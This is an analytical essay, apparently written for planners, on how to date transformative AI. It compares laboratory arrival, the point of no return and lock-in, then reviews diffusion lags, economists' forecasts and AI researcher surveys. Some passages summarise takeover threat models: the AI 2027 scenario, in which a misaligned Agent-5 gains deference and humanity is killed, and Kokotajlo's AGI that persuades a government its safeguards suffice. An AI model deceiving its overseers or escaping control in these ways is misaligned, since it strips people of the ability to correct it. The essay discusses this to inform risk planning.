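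A better argument for the laboratory date is that the danger can begin before release. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes this point about safety testing in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), and applying it to the date of TAI is an inference. METR observed that the leading companies' safety policies, and its own earlier work, concentrated on testing models before public release. Manufacturers test cars and toys this way because the main risk is to the customer, but an AI model can endanger the public while its developer is still building it or using it internally. METR therefore recommended testing models earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and guarding them better against theft.

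*Beware delaying public deployment* illustrates the danger with AI 2027, a fictional but detailed scenario published in 2025. In late 2027 a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a successor, Agent-5, which does not share its developers' goals. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. In 2030 one of Agent-5's descendants kills off humanity. A planner who waited to step in until a system capable of taking over went on public sale would probably be too late, because the decisive event was handing AI research to Agent-4. The story is not evidence of how likely this is, but events could happen in this order.

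Bullock and McKernon offer another reason, although they use it to explain why transformation might come quickly rather than to defend a date. They call adoption "the wrong lens" if TAI takes the form of AGI agents, general systems that pursue their own goals. Transformation would not require anyone to buy the agents, and its pace would depend on their goals and on whether they can improve themselves and acquire resources.

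The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. This was a small example of an AI system affecting people who had not chosen to use it, but it fell far short of transforming society. To reshape the physical world, an AI agent would need robots, factories and power plants, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about how soon AI could run these without people.

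The argument from agents also applies more narrowly than it first appears to. Bullock and McKernon accept that TAI might arrive as a set of narrow systems or services, and those would still have to spread in the ordinary way. Qureshi's 2024 article for the same series went further, describing transformation as coming *only* from sufficiently widespread adoption. The two articles appeared within weeks of each other and seem to conflict on this point. Even an agent becomes dangerous only when somebody runs it, which favours the second row of the table over the first.

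Scenarios are also clearer when each parameter measures one thing, a reason none of these authors spells out. In one possible world, a laboratory builds TAI in 2029 and society takes eleven years to change. In another, the laboratory succeeds in 2038 and society takes two. Both reach transformation in 2040, so a planner who recorded only that date would treat them as the same. Yet governments in the first world have about a decade to study the technology before most of its effects arrive, while those in the second have at most two years. Separating the date of arrival from the date of transformation also lets planners include a deliberate delay, such as the pause before deployment that Bostrom has discussed.

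Policy affects the date of arrival as well as the speed of adoption, so the two can't be neatly separated. Governments and companies can change the arrival date through chip restrictions and spending decisions. Adoption can also affect arrival. In Qureshi's scenario Rising Tide, developers can no longer afford enough computing power to keep improving their models. Their existing products then attract investment, which pays for more computing power and better products, and the cycle repeats until they reach TAI. Slower adoption of those products would have delayed TAI. A planner who combines every arrival date with every speed of adoption will therefore include some rather unlikely worlds.

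The laboratory date also has two practical advantages. First, a developer could in principle recognise TAI on the day it passed the relevant tests, whereas nobody can date a social transformation until it is well under way. Outsiders would benefit less from this, because the developer can keep its results secret. Second, existing forecasts mostly concern development, so planners who use the laboratory date can draw on them without converting them. Qureshi reads the predictions in the 2024 review this way, and notes that the AI Impacts surveys told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. However, the convenience of the laboratory date doesn't show that it is the right date to plan around.

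The reasons based on danger are the strongest, at least for people who worry about existential risk. They will be less convincing to anyone who thinks AI's effects depend mostly on how it spreads.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US bodies also announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

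Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI what the agencies had been referring to. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers, working independently of the other's, discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are as old as the methods themselves, and they do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

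Both companies had expected to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems to finish sooner. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A planner who waited for the release of these models before reconsidering the timetable would have started late. In this case, a capability changed strategy while it existed only in laboratories, much as one would expect from the argument for the laboratory date.

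Even here, the spread of the capability matters as much as its arrival. Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about what others might do, and pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the US agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to get such capabilities eventually, and want to strengthen the country's systems before then. The discovery gave defenders reason to hurry, and how long they have depends on how soon an attacker can do the same thing. More than 100 companies had given a similar warning in August, saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

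The defence has to spread too, because every organisation that uses the old cryptography must find and replace it, and some of it is built into hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cites British guidance that large organisations should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035. If attackers needed five years to reproduce the discovery, an organisation on that timetable would then be exposed for about three years.

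Others also changed their plans only because the companies disclosed the discovery. If the companies had kept quiet, the models would have been just as capable, but the NSA might have carried on as before. Outsiders still cannot date the discovery precisely, because the companies will say only that it happened in recent months. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the government had not named the affected algorithms, leaving security experts to work from hints. Soghoian feared that people would panic and rush the migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could knock important systems offline. Acting on a laboratory date carries these risks when few people know what the laboratory has found.

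AI was also not the only reason to hurry. Governments had been preparing for quantum computers for years, and a US executive order of June 2026 had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems. Speeding up an existing plan is much easier than making a new one, and TAI might well arrive in an area where nobody has a plan.

Finding flaws in cryptography is also a specialised ability, and it does not show that the models could transform society. It has an unusually direct effect on strategy because an attacker might need to use it only once. A model that excelled only at office work would give outsiders much less reason to change their plans before its release.

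For some data, even the discovery of a weakness in the encryption came too late. Intelligence agencies are thought to be collecting encrypted messages that they cannot yet read, hoping to decrypt them later, a practice described in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The owner of a message can encrypt the original again with a better method, but can do nothing about a copy someone else holds. The message needed the better encryption before it was copied, possibly years before any AI model found a weakness.

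### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that planners should look for the point of no return for AI as a whole, the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Someone who expects AI systems to take control of the world in 2040 might start a project that produces results in 2038, but the outcome could be settled long before the takeover.

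Kokotajlo describes three ways in which this could happen:

- A developer has a superhuman agent and still keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Other developers are about to build their own, and there is too little time to persuade them not to.
- Many weak and narrow AI systems are spreading through the economy. Their capabilities improve much faster than safety methods, and they earn so much money that politicians will not slow them down.
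- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risks seriously.

In the first case, the point of no return comes after TAI exists in a laboratory but before anyone deploys it. In the other two, it could come before TAI exists.

It could also come before the economy shows much effect, as Kokotajlo argued in a second 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Before AI can speed up world economic growth, companies have to design new products, test them and build factories, and the AI has to be cheap enough to compete with human workers. Gaining political influence might take only one very clever system, which could be worth running even at a million dollars a day.

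In one of the essay's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is poor at recognising and handling objects, but good at science and at predicting what people will do. It might persuade the government that the existing safeguards are enough when they are not, after which nobody could stop it. At $10,000 an hour, it would fail the wages clause in Karnofsky's definition by a wide margin. On that clause alone, the point of no return would have passed before TAI arrived even in a laboratory.

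Kokotajlo also offers a historical comparison. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Many of the people under European rule had therefore lost the chance to prevent it at least 150 years before growth picked up. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and this one involves many separate conquests over several centuries. Still, it shows that power can change hands before an economic boom.

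For a long project, the point of no return is a better deadline than the laboratory date. Suppose a charity starts an eight-year treaty campaign in January 2027 and expects TAI to arrive in a laboratory in January 2036. The campaign would finish a year before TAI arrives. But if persuasion tools make agreement impossible from January 2033, it finishes two years too late. If instead the developer keeps TAI under control until January 2039, and governments can still bargain until then, the charity has four years to spare.

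Nobody knows how to forecast this date. Recognising it would require knowing everything that people could still have done, which may be impossible even afterwards. The date also differs between actors, since a charity may lose its influence years before the government of a country with a large AI industry does. If the transition goes well, the date may never come. Kokotajlo adds that influence might fade over several years and may already be fading.

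A laboratory date is easier to define, and people have published many forecasts of it or something close to it. A planner can start from one of these forecasts and ask whether the last useful day for each project is likely to fall before or after the forecast date. The answer may be very different for a treaty, which needs several governments to cooperate, than for a security upgrade, which a single company can carry out.

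### When the impact is locked in

A third possible date is the one on which a transformation becomes more or less certain to happen. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, described this idea in a footnote to *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019). Open Philanthropy thought there was a decent chance that, within the next few decades, developments in AI would have "locked in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, though it did not necessarily expect the impact itself to have happened by then. Muehlhauser compared this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may already have been essentially guaranteed although most of them had not yet happened.

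Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast is much closer to a laboratory date. In a footnote, Muehlhauser gives a chance of at least 10% that TAI "will be developed" by 2036. The footnote about lock-in is a separate one, and it refers only to the next few decades.

Lock-in could come before TAI arrives in any laboratory. If enough companies and governments were determined to build it, and the remaining technical problems were clearly solvable, somebody would succeed even if the leading company gave up. Lock-in could also come later, because a company might build TAI and not deploy it. The laboratory date would then have passed, but nothing would yet guarantee that society will change.

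It also differs from the point of no return, because a guaranteed transformation can still turn out well or badly. Even if it was too late by 1810 to prevent Britain's industrialisation, people could still make it less cruel, and Parliament had yet to pass most of the laws that would limit child labour in factories.

The lock-in date therefore suits a planner choosing between preventing a transformation and preparing for one. A government considering a ban on TAI would want to know whether a ban could still work. An education ministry or a pension fund, whose commitments last forty years, might care more about whether the change is coming than about exactly when a laboratory makes it possible.

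It is hard to know that an impact is locked in, because that requires ruling out everything that might still prevent it, including a war, a worldwide ban or an unexpected technical dead end. Even with two centuries of hindsight, Muehlhauser wrote only that the impact "may have been" guaranteed in 1810.

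## How long social and economic change lags behind capability

A planner who knew exactly when a laboratory would build TAI would still not know how soon afterwards society would change. Estimates of this lag differ widely. In their post for Convergence Analysis, Bullock and McKernon suggest that a new AI technology may come into widespread, significant use within months or a couple of years of being developed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades.

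### What takes the time

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages. Invention produces new methods and more capable models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products. Diffusion is the wider spread of their use through society, sometimes along with new laws and new ways of organising firms. TAI's arrival in a laboratory belongs to the invention stage, so most of the process could still lie ahead.

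A firm that wants to use an AI system has to connect it to its own records and change who does what. Much of what its employees know is not written down, so the system may have to learn it on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this learning to happen separately in each industry and, for complex tasks, in each organisation, partly because privacy concerns stop firms from sharing data. Products also need a lot of ordinary software. Social media recommender systems run on general machine-learning models, but people still had to write about a million lines of code around them.

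Poor reliability causes further delay, and testing does not always reveal it. The medical software company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that cannot help a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis. A much more capable AI might have spotted this error, but a hospital would still want to see it work on real patients before relying on it.

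Regulators often insist on such evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they are right to. In earlier work, the two listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason, because complex models' failures are harder to anticipate. Part of the gap may also exist because the newer methods predict people's behaviour only slightly better than the old ones, which would leave little reason to switch.

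Some delays are physical. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three for design and seven for trials. An AI that cut the design to a week would still leave seven years of trials, so development would be only about 1.4 times as fast, however capable the AI was. Firms also need chips, power stations and data centres to run AI on a large scale, and robots if the work is manual.

These delays can overlap. A government can draft rules while companies build data centres, and some of the work can happen before TAI exists. A bank that has already connected a weaker model to its records, trained its staff and satisfied its regulator might need only a few weeks to switch to a better one. The lag therefore depends partly on how widely people are using weaker AI when TAI arrives.

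### Electricity in factories

The standard example of a long lag is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. Electricity did little for productivity until about the early 1920s, nearly 40 years later.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through a system of rotating shafts and belts. Many owners began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The big improvements came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of production instead of around the shafts. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, owners also had to change how they organised work, hired people and trained them. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Nobody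 knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

The lag would be even longer if measured from a laboratory date, since usable dynamos were on the market in the 1870s. But there are two reasons to expect a shorter lag for AI. Factories are expensive and last for decades, so an owner with a sound steam-powered building had good reason to wait, whereas an office can change its software in a year. A sufficiently capable AI could also plan its own installation, write the software and train the staff, while electricity could not help anyone redesign a factory.

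The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good example of this lag, because studying it helped economists to predict the delayed payoff from information technology. He would give equal weight to the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technologies, and to the boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early. Productivity figures are therefore an unreliable guide to how far a technology has spread, because they can rise without a new technology or stop rising while people are still finding uses for one.

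### The case against a capability date

Kapoor and Narayanan's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) concludes that if change always depends on slow diffusion, perhaps planners should not organise their thinking around a capability date at all. It is about AGI, but most of the argument applies equally to dating TAI by its arrival in a laboratory.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, because everyone can see an explosion, and the bomb affected the war and world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Experts already disagreed in 2025 about whether OpenAI's o3 model qualified as AGI, and its release had no transformative effect. They write that if a company announced it had built AGI, this would not be "an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers.

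On the benefits, they argue that even a very capable system raises output only as industries build products around it and reorganise. As AI takes over some tasks, those tasks become cheap and people move to others, so sudden mass unemployment is unlikely. On the harms, they distinguish a system's capability, meaning the problems it can solve, from its power to spend money, order materials or direct experiments, which depends on what people allow it to do. They think people can keep withholding that power, however capable the system becomes, because badly supervised AI is bad for business and regulators can punish its use.

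They also object to the idea of testing for AGI in a laboratory. OpenAI once defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which a laboratory test cannot determine. On this view, people can tell only in retrospect that a system was transformative, and calling it "capable of" transforming society does not avoid the problem.

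American export controls on AI chips may delay Chinese developers by a few months. That delay matters a great deal if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, but very little if the benefits take decades to spread. In the latter case, Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer that governments help firms adopt AI well.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is persuasive as a criticism of using the laboratory date to predict wages, employment or growth, but less so as a reason to ignore the date altogether. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although an army can adopt a weapon without waiting for the rest of the economy. They also accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They say it might lead to "some discontinuities in impact", and they want early warning of it. They object that definitions of AGI do not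 capture it, because a system could meet those definitions while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting them. So they too would watch for a particular capability in the laboratory, one close to the AI-research threshold that Cotra adopted in 2022.

A blogger writing as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, largely accepts the slow timetable but rejects the conclusion that AI is a normal technology. In the blogger's view, Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that people will still recognise the labour market in 2035, but AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A slow change can be as deep as a fast one, though it gives people longer to respond.

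### Large effects before wide adoption

In an April 2025 conversation with Narayanan, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra raised several objections and suggested that they were asking different questions. Narayanan was asking when AI would reach the last doctor's surgery and law office, which depends on the most cautious adopters. Cotra wanted to know where the first explosive consequences might appear. Criminals and terrorists do not wait for a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce, so harmful uses could come long before most useful ones.

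Narayanan asked for specific examples, and they discussed two. One was cybersecurity, where Narayanan thought the world was in "a pretty good place" because defenders can also use AI to look for weaknesses. Narayanan added that evidence of the balance shifting towards attackers would suggest a capability level at which to consider slowing down. Since then, researchers testing unreleased models have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Defenders found these weaknesses first, so the discovery doesn't show that attackers now have the advantage, but attackers benefit if replacement cryptography spreads slowly.

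Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the world is badly prepared for pandemics, with or without AI. Cotra described a hypothetical experiment in which AI talks random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan preferred to control the materials, for example by screening orders, but conceded that "some version of a pause" on AI development could be justified if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. In that case, the capability would have changed policy before anyone had used it in an attack.

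Cotra's main worry was that companies might use AI almost entirely for further research. They would sell just enough to keep investors interested, and would not bother to perfect products such as a personal assistant, because that would be much easier once their AI had improved. The effects on everyone else would then come late and all at once. People would have had little practice with weaker versions, so they would not have made the preparations that might otherwise shorten the lag, or learned from smaller accidents.

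Narayanan thought this unlikely, arguing that AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use. Self-driving cars have to learn in real traffic, and their developers spent two decades collecting that experience safely, while AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. If most valuable work resembles driving, companies cannot get far ahead in private. Narayanan also thought the companies had been putting more effort into products than they wanted to. Sales figures partly support this. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that business customers supplied more than 40% of its revenue. However, a company can sell one model while its researchers use a better one.

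The disagreement depends largely on how well skills carry over from one kind of work to another. In Cotra's illustration, 10 million practice runs on video games reduce the number of real examples an AI needs to learn a lawyer's work from 10 million to 10,000. If 100 law firms each provided 100 examples a month, they would need one month to supply 10,000 and 83 years to supply 10 million. *AI as Normal Technology* is much more plausible in the second case. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the paper, mentions one way the first case might come about. An AI that becomes a superhuman programmer may pick up general skills, such as planning and managing a task, that help it advance in other fields without much feedback.

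Cotra also suggested that AI might be unreliable because it is bad at noticing its own mistakes and at learning from a few examples. If so, developers might not have to remove errors one at a time in each industry, because AI that did these things as well as people do could become reliable in many jobs at about the same time. Narayanan still expected reliability to take a long time, but agreed that this isn't logically necessary.

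Both said what evidence would matter. Narayanan would be impressed by an AI that learned a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a laboratory. Cotra asked about AI companies letting their own systems lead teams, decide on purchases and move significant sums of money. Narayanan said that seeing this would "substantially change" his views, and he supported rules that would let outsiders see it. Neither had that information. A planner estimating the lag has good reason to ask for it, since a short lag would first be visible inside these companies.

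AI might also speed up its own adoption. Bullock and McKernon point out that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, faster than any earlier consumer application. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making software available is not the same as people using it well. If AI could also do the integration work, this objection would be much weaker for offices, but it would still hold wherever the delay comes from clinical trials, planning permission or building power stations.

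### Use and measured effects in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI had announced that it had passed two million businesses and one billion active users, roughly one person in eight worldwide, according to CTV News. That is fast growth for a product launched in November 2022. But a count of weekly users doesn't distinguish someone who asks for one recipe a week from a programmer who works with AI all day.

In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both figures imply that AI raised output by about a quarter in the hours when people used it. Workers would easily notice a gain of that size, but it would be hard to see in national statistics if it applied to only one hour in fifty.

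Many people can use AI without an obvious jump in national productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) starts from an unremarkable 2025 figure of 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity, and reports that any effect of AI on the whole economy is still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. AI may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what growth would have been without it, and firms that are reorganising spend time on work that raises productivity only later. These figures are also weak evidence about TAI, which would be far more capable than the AI people were using.

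Karger and colleagues review mixed evidence on jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment had fallen by a relative 13% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no greater in firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Speeding up one stage of a job can also achieve little if the next stage can't keep up. If AI helped scientists produce hypotheses much faster than they could test them, the backlog would grow while the number of discoveries stayed about the same. After TAI, the size of the backlog would depend on the kind of tests needed. A better AI could do calculations quickly, but tests that involved mice or telescopes would still require waiting.

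### Economic forecasts for a given level of capability

Nobody can observe the lag after TAI yet, so researchers have asked people what they expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

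In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or integration problems could delay its use. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenario therefore rules out high running costs and poor reliability as causes of delay, but other causes remain possible.

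These were the economists' median forecasts:

| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (average over five years) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth of total factor productivity (average over five years) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 63% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
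| Share of working hours assisted by generative AI | 3% | 10% | 24% | 40% | 62% |

Even with rapid progress, the economists expected AI to assist only about a quarter of working hours in 2030, and to leave more than a third unassisted in 2050. Their GDP growth forecast under rapid progress would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050 than their overall forecast would. That is a big difference, but far short of an industrial revolution in twenty years. Productivity growth would also fall just short of three times its historical rate, the threshold Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use to define TAI. The people working on AI expected GDP growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s if progress was rapid. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% a year that some economists have discussed.

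The economists' most common explanation was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and many mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers. They also pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. But delay alone may not explain their forecasts. Their second growth forecast covers 2045 to 2049, 15 to 19 years after the rapid scenario is complete, and is hardly higher than the first. If they expected enormous growth once firms adapted, they would probably have forecast more of it by then. The survey doesn't show whether they expect a longer lag or a modest eventual effect.

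The economists were also very unsure. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. A planner who used only the middle figure would ignore this wide range.

Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed more about the economic effects of a given level of AI progress than about how fast AI would progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people differ about the future of AI and largely agree on the economics. For GDP growth in 2030, disagreement over the speed of AI progress accounted for 0.3% of the total variation in the forecasts, while disagreement over what would happen at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1%. Most of the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. These economists would therefore disagree nearly as much even if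 they all knew the date of TAI.

The survey may understate the possible effects. Its website prominently displayed historical data, which could have drawn people towards familiar numbers, and few of the invited experts took part. Economists may also have interpreted the "rapid" progress scenario differently, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may have been about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because most people who departed from the scenario did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

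The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* links rapid AI progress to a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies and a ten-year rise in life expectancy, but many of its forecasters doubted that people would be more satisfied with their lives as a result.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that it would be on the level of agriculture and a further 11% chance that it would be on the level of the rise of humans. Yet the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about one in five. Some of the experts therefore seem to expect an enormous impact before AGI. The panel's definition of AGI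 helps explain this, since it requires a commercially available system that can outperform most professionals in every non-physical occupation. With a threshold that high, society could change before AGI arrives, which would make the lag negative.

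## What surveys and models say about the date, and what they measure

The panel's median of 2050 is one of many dates a planner could choose. Forecasts published in 2026 put some version of human-level AI between 2027 and 2098. Forecasters disagree about the technology, but a good part of that spread exists because they are dating different events. Before using a forecast, a planner needs to know what event it dates and whether that event would happen in a laboratory or in the wider economy.

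### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the largest round, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues. The survey asked one random group when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and another when "full automation of labour" would arrive. Labour is fully automatable in this sense when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The instructions to both groups included "Think feasibility, not adoption".

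The two milestones ought to fall close together. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Yet the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. The other rounds show the same pattern:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
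|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts collected the newest figures in December 2024 but released them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that about 10% of the researchers invited had replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample.

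Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. That year, 2047, is not the answer of a typical respondent. The average has a narrow margin of error because the sample is large, but this margin doesn't measure agreement among the researchers, whose individual curves differ enormously.

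The wording of the question also affects the date a lot. Half the respondents estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half named the years by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The published date combines both sets of answers. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift in the published date between 2022 and 2023.

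That shift was probably still real, since even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 answer. Its size is harder to trust. For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. It is odd that the date for "every task" moved 13 times as far.

### Tasks, jobs and the missing decades

Qureshi's 2024 review for Convergence Analysis suggests that the gap between HLMI and full automation may come from the word "automation", which implies that machines are already doing the work. Some respondents may therefore have dated adoption despite the instruction. If so, the HLMI answers are the ones to use for a laboratory date, and the difference between the two dates might seem to be an estimate of the lag between capability and large economic change.

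People can misread the term this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, write that full automation in the survey requires economic deployment as well as capability, which is the opposite of the question's wording. Language models drafted most of that review and the human authors checked it, so the error is unusual evidence. It shows that the misreading is easy to make, but not how many researchers made it in 2023.

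The survey provides a rough test of Qureshi's explanation. Before estimating when full automation would happen, the same respondents estimated when four occupations would become "fully automatable". They expected this in roughly the 2030s for truck drivers and retail salespeople, and considerably later for surgeons and AI researchers. Respondents who took "automatable" to mean "automated" must have expected driverless lorries to replace nearly all truck drivers within a decade or two. Some AI researchers may believe that, but it makes Qureshi's explanation less convincing as an account of the whole gap.

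The order of the questions could explain as much of the gap. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of four occupations, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to become automatable and date that too. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing diplomats or nursery teachers will probably give a late date for full automation. Those who dated HLMI had instead first answered questions about tasks from a list of 39, and respondents gave all but six of these a better than even chance of being achieved within ten years. This explanation does not require anyone to have ignored an instruction. AI Impacts could test it by asking about the hardest job before asking about HLMI.

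Two other differences probably matter less. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain the 69-year gap only if a great many of them expected a catastrophe. Respondents may also think of tasks as narrow and well specified, and of jobs as including unwritten responsibilities. That would make jobs seem harder to automate, but the extra difficulty seems unlikely to account for seven decades.

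The date for full automation is also fragile because it can depend on extrapolation. Respondents who received the fixed-years version were usually asked about no more than 50 years ahead. If one of them thought full automation was still unlikely by 2073, the shape of the fitted curve determined when it became likely. The combined date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then by 13. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the two dates, and the 2024 survey does not explain it either.

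Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is only a rough check, because the calculation ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time.

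A planner who wants a laboratory date therefore has good reason to prefer the HLMI figure, as Qureshi does, but should not use the gap as an estimate of the lag. HLMI would easily satisfy Karnofsky's wages clause, so anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should give TAI, as that clause defines it, at least a 50% chance by then.

### Models based on computing power

A modeller can forecast the date without a survey by estimating how much computation it would take to train TAI and when somebody will be able to buy that much. The two best-known models of this kind assume that systems trained with more computing power will keep becoming more capable (the scaling hypothesis).

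Cotra's 2020 model is usually called "biological anchors" because its first step starts from living things. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and considered several ways of estimating how much computation it would take to train a model on a comparable scale. The lowest estimate compares training to a person's development and counts the operations a brain would perform over about a billion seconds, or 32 years, which come to 10^24. The highest counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Most of the others combine the size of the brain with what researchers know about how much training neural networks need. Cotra weighted the estimates to produce a probability distribution for the amount of computation.

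The second step combines three trends. Chips become cheaper, better algorithms reduce the computation needed, and the richest developers become willing to spend more. For each year, the model compares the largest training run somebody would pay for with the distribution from the first step. Cotra's median date was 2052, but Cotra has since moved the forecast earlier, partly by adopting a lower bar for TAI in 2022.

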